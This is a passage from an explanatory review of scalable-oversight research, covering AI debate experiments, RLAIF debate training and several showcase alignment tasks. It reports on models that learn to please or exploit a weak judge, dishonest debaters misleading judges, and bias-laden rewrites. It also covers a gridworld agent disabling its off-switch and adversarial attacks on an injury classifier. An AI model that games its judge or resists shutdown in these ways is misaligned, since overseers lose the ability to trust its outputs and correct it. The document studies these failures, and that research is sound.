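| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 5 minutes | Both sides' quotations, no arguments | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | None | Consultancy | 74% | 84% |

The ranges in the first row cover three groups of questions, and the second row covers judges who had only a weak incentive to abstain when unsure. Neither study by Parrish and colleagues found a reliable benefit from the arguments.

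Michael and colleagues filled one gap left by the digit game by showing that an opponent can help judges. Dishonest consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the crucial evidence from a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent could have quoted it. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies, and revealed less of the story.

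These results are compatible with those of Parrish and colleagues, whose judges could search the story themselves and whose comparison group already saw quotations from both sides. Michael and colleagues didn't test opposing quotations without arguments, so the opponent may have helped mainly by supplying evidence. They also used experienced debaters, let judges ask questions and allowed debates to continue until the judge was satisfied. Because they changed all of this at once, their results can't show which change mattered most.

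The ten-point advantage is also fairly uncertain. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers introduced consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, with a somewhat different mix of participants. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 defended wrong answers poorly, so an opponent had less deception to expose.

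An accuracy of 84% would have failed OpenAI's earlier standard. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5%, because some questions were faulty or ambiguous. Some of the judges' errors also looked fixable. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had not used the evidence well, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round. But judges were also overconfident. In debates between people, they were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure of an answer.

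Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, possibly because their debates were about stories, where a debater can often settle a dispute by quoting a line instead of working through the long chain of reasoning that a physics dispute can require. Irving commented in 2025 that follow-up experiments had been too underpowered, in various ways, to detect the problem. In the same discussion, Barnes argued that experiments should use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and should test whether those judges reach the right answer "with very high reliability" instead of whether debate beats a baseline.

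## Does debate help when language models do the arguing?

GPT-4 argued poorly when Michael and colleagues used it as a debater in 2023. A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a clearly positive result with the same kind of science-fiction stories.

To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model standing in for the judge rated most convincing. The judges chose between two answers without reading the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations actually appeared in it.

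| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a single consultant became more persuasive. Models were also more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, which fits the 2018 claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

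### Missing facts or missing ability

The judges in that study lacked only access to the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate would also help judges who lacked ability. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. In three sets, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

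When judges couldn't see the article, debate made all but the weakest more accurate than they were alone. When they could see everything, the benefit mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 improved slightly, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable change. On the text questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after judging a debate between copies of itself than when it answered directly.

The result therefore depended largely on the information asymmetry that these experiments took from the digit game. A judge who can't read the story is close to guessing, so almost any genuine quotation helps. On a maths problem, the judge already has the facts and needs better reasoning, which is harder to convey in a short argument. Even in the hidden-article tests, judges did best when they could read the article themselves.

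Some real supervisors will lack facts, for example because nobody has time to read the full record of what an AI agent did. The positive results are relevant to them, as long as they can check quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that otherwise a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones. That trade-off is probably good in training, because approving a wrong answer reinforces it.

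### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a way to predict when debate would help a judge who can see the whole problem. A model called the proposer writes a computer program or solves a logic puzzle. A critic, a copy of the same model, reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. After two rounds of argument, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Neither condition forces a model to defend an answer it would reject, which makes this baseline fairer than the usual consultancy.

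The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones. For each kind of solution, it combines two quantities:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For correct solutions, precision is the share of solutions approved by the judge that are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 60.8%. Its F1 is 0.756 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

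The results for the five pairings of debater and judge were:

| Debater / judge | Task | No critic | Full debate | One critique, no rebuttals | Correct verdicts the judge had checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.766 | 0.906 | 0.896 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.615 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.846 | 98% |
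| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 0.773 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.752 | 53% |

The last column refers to full debates and comes from a review of transcripts. Debate helped the first three pairings and made no reliable difference to the other two.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, where the critics were about as good as the judges and the judges checked less once a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge checked 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer, compared with 31% in debates.

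Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at checking answers. Debate's supporters often assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one, but that doesn't explain the results. It was true of the debaters in all five pairings, including the two where debate didn't help.

In the three successful pairings, the critic mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and hardly changed how often they rejected correct ones. One critique was enough to produce this improvement. Judges reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94–99% of cases, so the rebuttals contributed almost nothing.

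The experiment covered only five pairings, and it can't show which condition matters more because both failed together. The size of the effect also depended on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14 points to 7.

In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added competition mathematics and reported in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate now helped five of eight pairings. But one of the new successes depends on the baseline. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with the proposer's defence but no critic, yet it scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The critic made up for the harm done by the proposer's defence, and leaving out the defence worked just as well.

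The update also raises doubts about how much the judges were checking. On the code problems, the larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was largely "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, although problems that mislead a critic are probably harder for the judge too. Their earlier review found that this judge checked nearly all its correct verdicts, so it may have worked through the solutions and then deferred to the critic anyway.

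A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected in the comments that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary, and that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The criticism is fair if the aim is to test the 2018 proposal. The experiment is better evidence that a competent second opinion helps than that adversarial debate does.

### People and models as judges

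Those judges were all language models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and model judges on subjects that few people know well. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement was that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the other was that it focused on exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements in each pair, and no source text was hidden from the judges.

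The study had 507 human participants across five conditions. In the main debate condition, each person chose a statement, read a debate of three short turns per side and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a reliable change.

This is encouraging, because the debaters had to explain an unfamiliar subject instead of just quoting a text. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and ten points behind the consultancy group, so some of the rise may have been a return towards the average. After the arguments, the two groups were nine points apart, a smaller difference than the 16-point rise suggests. Accuracy of 57.6% is also far below the 90% that OpenAI wanted from its physics debates.

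Other judges read a debate and then answered a question on a related subtopic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, worked better, with group accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that could be due to chance. Three other large models showed no reliable change. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

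Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human oversight but doubtful for oversight by weaker models. The comparison is not quite fair because the large models already knew most of the answers and had less room to improve. After the debates, they were still much more accurate than the people. In another version, the researchers told the models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic, which lowered the starting accuracy of most of the large models to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but the other three large models barely changed.

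The way an argument is presented can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates between models about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias in human judgement. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

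The researchers used only rewrites that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so typical debates may contain less effective rhetoric. But training against a judge rewards a debater for anything that changes verdicts. The effect could therefore be larger in training, unless the honest side learns the same techniques and cancels it out.

### Training models through debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested debate as a training method. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model's verdicts provide the reward.

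The experiment used difficult competition mathematics. A single model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played two roles, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. Each debate went as follows:

1. The generator writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides eight separate times whether the final answer is correct.
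4. The generator's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight verdicts favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
5. Training adjusts the model in both roles, while the judge stays frozen.

The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon rose above it, so for most of the training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

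The baseline was the same procedure without a critic. The researchers also trained a model on the true answers, to estimate the best result a perfect judge could produce. Otherwise they used the true answers only to measure accuracy. The highest accuracy on problems kept out of training was 72.63% for the baseline, 74.74% for debate and 77.30% with the true answers. To express debate's benefit, they divided its improvement over the baseline by the largest improvement that seemed possible:

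share of the gap recovered = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

The 45% corresponds to a gain of about two percentage points. It is also less certain than it looks because it rests on four debate runs, three baseline runs and a single run with the true answers. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

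The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as in the reward-model experiments of Gao and colleagues. The generator had learned to please the judge at the expense of correct mathematics. The judge's assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. This would be valuable where nobody knows the true answers, because a developer couldn't tell when to stop training.

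Some of the delay may have come from slower learning. For the debates, the researchers made each training adjustment a quarter as large, and only half of the training examples improved the generator's solutions. Slower learning would probably also postpone reward hacking, but it wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak. The researchers say they don't fully understand why debate kept the judge reliable.

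### Critics that exploit the judge

The result depended on limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy then collapsed. The paper concludes that debate training probably teaches current models to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict the players. A word limit is a crude restriction, since a subtle mistake can take more than 150 words to explain.

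Even with the limits, the critics were not very honest. Some of their objections identified real gaps in a solution, but others were quibbles or empty emphasis. The researchers tried telling the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws, but it ended up behaving just like a critic told to attack, because the reward influenced it more than the instructions did.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this in principle. Only the generator's first answer matters once training is over, so they compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as forcefully as possible, whatever the truth. This is a reasonable way to use debate, but it means giving up the hope that both debaters would learn to tell the truth.

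The critic also had difficulty convincing the judge of the truth. In a separate test, the researchers used the true answers to train a critic. It learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent or too hard to change for the critic to learn from them.

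Another team ran a similar experiment in 2026, with easier maths problems and smaller models. When the judge was weak, debate again produced more accurate solutions than training with the judge alone. But in a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct solutions, and the judge's verdicts became much less accurate. The generator still kept improving, perhaps because the judge remained more likely to approve a correct solution than an incorrect one.

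Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's model could already solve most of its problems, which they think led that team to restrict the model's reasoning artificially. Their own task left more to learn. Still, the two results are more similar than they first appear, because critics exploited the judge in both projects and DeepMind had to add word limits to curb the exploitation.

It is unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated the effect of training by generating 50 solutions per question, with 50 critiques of each, and selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding an ordinary critique prevented this. Selecting stronger critiques made almost no further difference. In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, however, critics that were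 not trained alongside the generator did no better than the baseline. Unlike selecting from existing answers, training can produce new ways of fooling a judge, so the critic may need to adapt only when the generator is trained.

Extra rounds of debate helped when the judge was weakened but made no difference with the normal judge. DeepMind's researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Letting the generator reply to the critic then kept the judge reliable for longer and brought accuracy almost up to the level reached with the normal judge.

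### The 2018 claim in late 2026

The 2018 proposal combined several claims, and the evidence for them now varies:

| Claim | Evidence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the truth is easier than lying | Some support | Questions with known answers, debated by models that had already been trained to be honest |
| An opponent helps the judge more than a single adviser does | Considerable support | Clearest when the adviser sometimes has to defend a wrong answer; otherwise it depends on the critic and the judge |
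| Debate helps a judge with questions it can't settle alone | Strong support when the judge lacks facts, mixed when it lacks ability | Quotations the judge can trust, or a critic that is better than the judge at spotting mistakes |
| Training through debate improves answers | Early support | Competition mathematics, with word limits in the most successful experiment |
| Both debaters learn to be honest | No support so far | Critics attacked correct solutions even when told not to |
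| Longer debates let a weak judge follow harder arguments | Little support | Replies helped a deliberately weakened judge, but usually not a stronger one |

None of these experiments used models that training had already made deceptive, and none trained debaters on tasks without a checkable answer. Kenton and colleagues regard the second gap as the most critical open question, since developers would need debate for those tasks. They also scored only the final answer, so a judge who found a flaw in a solution might still have had to solve the problem to know whether the answer was right. According to the prime-counting argument, debate would spare the judge that work, but this remains largely untested with language models.

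## How did showcase tasks for other alignment methods fare?

Four other methods became known through small tasks and later underwent harder tests. Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab, tried to build a story-writing system that never describes an injury. OpenAI taught a model to solve hard puzzles by combining the answers to easier ones. Researchers at Oregon State University and UC Berkeley trained agents in tiny grid worlds to avoid needless damage. Anthropic released a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

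These cases are useful because researchers published details of both the first task and the harder test, and because the methods have different aims. They aren't a random sample of alignment research, since people tend to remember demonstrations that were striking or went wrong, and methods that researchers abandoned after the first task have no later test to examine. The four cases can therefore show how a small task informs or misleads people, but not how often it does either.

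### A filter for injuries in fiction

Ordinary training makes a system good on average, but some mistakes could be so harmful that even one is too many. Adversarial training aims to remove rare mistakes of this kind. People or programs search for inputs that make the system fail, developers train it on those failures, and the process repeats.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on fan fiction. One language model took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated the chance that the new sentence introduced or worsened a physical injury. If the estimate was above a set threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another.

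Injuries were an arbitrary but sensible choice, because contractors without special training could usually recognise an injury even though nobody could write a formula for one. The same is true of many harms people worry about in more powerful systems. The team hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury.

Contractors first wrote passages that fooled the classifier, and GPT-3 paraphrased these to make more. The team then built a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's estimate and suggested replacements that would lower it. The team trained the final classifier on about 19,000 examples from these attacks.

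Filtering reduced the share of sentences containing an injury from about 2.4% to about 0.003%, but the classifier that achieved this had received no adversarial training. Most of the improvement came from a very strict threshold, under which the system rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury. The system discarded more than half of the proposed sentences, and people rated the remaining ones almost as highly as unfiltered ones. This showed that strict filtering can preserve most of the quality, at least on this task.

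Adversarial training itself made less difference:

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in a random test set | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated failure rate with filtering (95% range) | 0.003% (0–0.007%) | 0.002% (0–0.006%) |
| Contractors' time to find one failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The random test set had about 100,000 sentences, too few to confirm near-perfect reliability. A filter that lets no injuries through in 100,000 random trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.003%, at 95% confidence. Deliberate attacks were therefore the more informative test, and they took twice as long to succeed against the trained classifier.

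The classifier still failed badly. After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool for finding failures and produced a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough for it to pass. In an informal test with one contractor, the tool had seemed to make finding failures ten times faster, but when the team measured its benefit again, it only doubled the speed.

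In August 2022 Ziegler told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing". In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the Redwood Research team wrote that the tone of its original blog post had been "too positive" and that it regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. Adversarial training had not made failures any less common in random samples.

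One of the team's explanations was that it had asked contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible, so they mostly wrote about borderline injuries and its training data contained few blatant ones. The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of these attacks, which would make it look more robust than it was.

The task was also a problem, because a small model can miss an injury by not understanding the sentence. A larger model would probably do better, but that would be little evidence about alignment, where the main worry is a system that understands what it is doing. The team concluded that a better task would be one that only a capable model could fail.

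Redwood didn't regard the project as a negative result for adversarial training in general, because its own choices could explain the failure, such as updating the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the final version of the tool. That is a fair reading, but the project is still evidence against the hope that a first attempt would bring near-perfect reliability on an easy task. Redwood could detect this shortfall because it had set a demanding goal and measured failures, whereas the backflip video came with no success rate that a later test could contradict.

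### Building hard answers from easy ones

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification for tasks that are too large for a person to perform or judge as a whole. One example is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person may not be able to judge the designs directly, but can ask what each would cost, which passengers it would serve and what could go wrong. Training works as follows:

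1. The model starts by answering at random. A person answers the simplest questions alone, and the model learns to imitate those answers.
2. The person takes a slightly harder question, splits it into simple ones, gives these to copies of the model and combines their answers.
3. The model learns to produce the combined answer directly, without splitting the question.
4. The person uses the improved model to help with still harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

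As long as a person with several assistants does a little better than one assistant alone, the model always has something to learn from, so nobody has to supply the right answer to a hard question.

The researchers tested this on five puzzles that a computer can solve exactly. In one, the model sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to say where an item ends up after many repetitions. To find its position after eight shuffles, one can ask where it is after four, then where an item starting there would be after four more. Each of these questions splits into two about two shuffles, and those split into questions about a single shuffle, which can be answered directly from the rule. Another puzzle is to find the shortest distance between two points in a network.

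A short program, rather than a person, split the questions. The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computing per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. This was useful evidence about the training process, because training stayed stable even though the model learned from answers it had helped produce, which could have let early mistakes spread to the harder questions.

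The puzzles were much weaker evidence about the intended use, because each came with a known way to split it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's accompanying announcement, described the idea as in its very early stages and explained that the team had left people out for the time being because they would complicate the experiment.

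OpenAI tried a much harder task three years later. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, which were far too long for it to process at once. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book.

At each level, people wrote example summaries or chose between two of the model's attempts. They judged a summary only against the text the model had received, which might itself consist of summaries. The researchers estimated that collecting each judgement or example on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much.

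For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. People's summaries sometimes received the same scores, but were rated much higher on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

The results were more discouraging for building up supervision level by level. A model trained on only the opening passages and one summary combining them did about as well as a model trained at every level. The last model trained at every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues thought mistakes at the lower levels accumulated at higher levels. Such mistakes had been manageable in the puzzles, where the answer to a smaller question could be exactly right, but a summary always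 leaves something out.

Splitting a book also removes context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand, meaning he wants to dance with her. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. A slow build-up of resentment could also disappear if each sign of it was too minor for a chapter summary. Someone checking only the higher-level summaries couldn't notice either mistake.

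The book project showed that people could train a model on a task too long for them to check in full. But it didn't settle whether people can split up difficult tasks in general, because a program can cut any text into pieces. In October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* still called it an open question which tasks can usefully be split.

The same technique became a common way to handle long texts. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 summarise 100 recent books without special training. Readers marked 353 confusing points in summaries made by merging shorter ones, compared with 840 when GPT-4 read through the book and kept updating a single summary, but the updated summaries contained more detail. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) warn that repeated merging can amplify invented facts.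 They got better results by giving the model relevant parts of the original text again.

These later studies split tasks to get around a model's limited reading span, whereas the 2018 proposal was meant to help people supervise. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) returns to that purpose with a system that breaks a large request into a tree of smaller decisions. Users guide the model by choosing or ranking options, so they don't need to understand the whole task at once.

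### Penalties for side effects

A reward function usually covers only the task. A factory robot rewarded only for making widgets has no reason to avoid spilling paint or breaking a machine, and nobody can list every kind of damage in advance. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a general penalty called attainable utility preservation.

An agent's attainable utility for a goal is the amount of reward it could still get if it pursued that goal from now on. Breaking a machine lowers it for every goal that requires the machine. The researchers gave the agent a set of randomly generated "auxiliary" goals and penalised any action that changed its ability to achieve them, compared with doing nothing:

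adjusted reward = task reward − λ × (total change in attainable utilities / total attainable utility after doing nothing)

The designer chooses λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.67 and there are two auxiliary goals, each with an attainable utility of 10 if the agent does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where the agent can't get it out, lowers one of these utilities to 4. The penalty is 0.67 × 6/20, or about 0.2. Walking around the crate changes that utility by 1, so the penalty is about 0.03. The agent learns to go around the crate, although nobody specified that the crate mattered.

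The penalty also applies to increases in the agent's ability to pursue goals. If someone is about to switch the agent off, preventing this would leave it far more able to pursue almost any goal than doing nothing would. A penalty for losses alone would therefore allow the agent to disable its off-switch.

The researchers tested the method in five gridworlds, small environments made of squares, each designed around one kind of side effect. They compared it with an agent with no penalty and with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalised an agent for making situations harder to reach.

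| Test | No penalty | Relative reachability | New method, learned by trial and error | New method, with a perfect model of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't trap a crate in a corner | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Don't bump into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Don't disable the off-switch | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Don't rescue a vase and then put it back in danger | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
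| Don't block a pallet that is already moving | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The agent that passed every test could predict exactly what would happen over the next nine steps. The agent that learned by trial and error calculated its penalty by looking only one step ahead. Disabling the switch made little difference within one step, so the penalty was too small to stop the agent from doing it.

The gridworlds worked well for isolating a mechanism, since the researchers changed one design choice at a time and could explain each failure. They also expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same design choices, so the table is better evidence for those choices than for attainable utility as a measure.

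In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved from the gridworlds, which had dozens of possible states, to SafeLife, which has billions. SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Coloured cells on a large grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, and a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells. Green cells earned it nothing, and the researchers measured side effects by how much it disturbed them.

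The results, compared with an agent trained in the same way without a penalty, were:

| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 28% as much | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% as much | About the same |
| Create cells among more green ones | 63% as much | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% as much | 11% higher |

The method clearly worked outside the gridworlds, but comparing it with a cruder penalty better shows when it is needed. The researchers trained another agent that lost reward for any difference from the starting state. On the first three tasks, this agent caused about as few side effects as the new method or fewer, although it earned less reward. On the fourth, where the world changed by itself, it wandered around and usually earned nothing, so the new method was most valuable there.

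Side effects fell most on the easy task, the one the researchers had used to choose their settings. In the main comparison, they tested agents in the worlds where the agents had trained. In a separate experiment on the easy task, they gave the agent a new world for every game. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training worlds but stayed below those of the agent without a penalty.

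Why the method worked is less clear. The method needed about five auxiliary goals to get good results in the crate gridworld, which fits the idea that a wider range of goals protects more of the world. In SafeLife, a single randomly generated goal worked well, and using four or eight made the results worse. Turner and colleagues couldn't explain this. They suggested that the penalty might also have helped the agent learn the task, which would explain the higher rewards, but they hadn't designed it for that purpose.

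SafeLife also had no off-switch test, so it gave no evidence about whether agents would accept being switched off, which was arguably the most important gridworld result for AI safety. Its agents calculated the penalty one step ahead, as did the gridworld agent that failed the off-switch test. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) later adapted the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers.

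### A chatbot obsessed with a bridge

In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that brought almost any conversation round to the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) asked the model to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

The demonstration came from research into how language models represent ideas. A model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to one idea. Anthropic's researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe each list as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes one feature that became active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it.

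To steer the model, the researchers set that feature to an unusually high strength while the model was writing:

new internal state = old internal state + (chosen strength − current strength) × direction of the feature

The chatbot's behaviour was good evidence that the feature influenced the model's answers. If the feature had been active whenever a text mentioned the bridge but had no effect on what the model wrote next, turning it up would have done nothing.

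But the demonstration had no baseline. Someone who wants a chatbot to talk constantly about a bridge can tell it to. The bridge was also a convenient choice because anyone can see whether an answer mentions it. Changes that would make steering useful for alignment, such as making a model more honest or less biased, are much harder to see.

Anthropic soon tested steering on a harder case, social biases. Its *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) explained that examples such as the bridge had led researchers to think steering might be a promising way to change a model's behaviour. The results were mixed. Moderate steering could change some biases without much harm to the model's general abilities, but it also affected biases not obviously connected to the chosen feature. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future* reported that Anthropic also offered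 some outside developers access to a set of features.

*AxBench*, a set of tests by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, supplied the missing baseline in January 2025. It compared ways of steering two of Google's Gemma 2 models to write about a given concept, and ways of detecting a concept inside the models. Written instructions steered the models best, and further training came second. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. In detection, they did worse than a very simple method that takes the average internal state for texts containing the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it.

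Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported related problems in March 2025. It tested whether features from sparse autoencoders could help recognise harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training examples. On those unfamiliar kinds, a simple classifier that used the model's original activations was more accurate than one that used the features. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research lower priority. Its main experiment tested detection, so it provides less evidence about steering than *AxBench* does.

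Defenders of sparse autoencoders replied that some of these tests had used them badly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that a feature that activates when a model reads about something doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. When they kept only features with a strong effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accepted the negative results for concepts researchers already have in mind, but argued that sparse autoencoders are still useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for.

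That second reply fits the original demonstration fairly well, because Anthropic had used steering to check its interpretation of features that an automatic method had found. The later tests undermine the impression that turning up a feature is an especially good way to control a model, but not this use of steering. However, both tests used models other than Claude, and the quality of the features depends on how researchers train the autoencoder.

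Across the four cases, the later tests supported some claims and undermined others:

| Method and first task | What carried over | What didn't | What these experiments never tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, injury filter | More resistance to attacks like those used in training | Near-perfect reliability, or protection from blatant failures | Models capable enough to cause harm deliberately |
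| Iterated amplification, puzzles | Training a model on a task too long for people to check whole | Better results from training at the higher levels | People splitting up tasks that have no obvious parts |
| Attainable utility preservation, gridworlds | Fewer side effects in a much larger world, usually with little loss of reward | The benefit of using more auxiliary goals | Accepting shutdown in a complex world |
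| Feature steering, Golden Gate Claude | Changing behaviour by changing features | A clear advantage over instructions and simpler methods | Correcting harmful aims that a model conceals |

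## How does the choice of a demonstration change what it proves?

Researchers chose the injury filter, the puzzles, the gridworlds, the bridge, the backflip and the digits. When evidence reaches people through a process that favours some results, statisticians call the resulting distortion a selection effect. It can arise without anyone lying. Researchers choose the task, the settings, the training runs and the clips they show, then decide whether to publish. Later, researchers in the field remember some demonstrations and forget others.

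### The task

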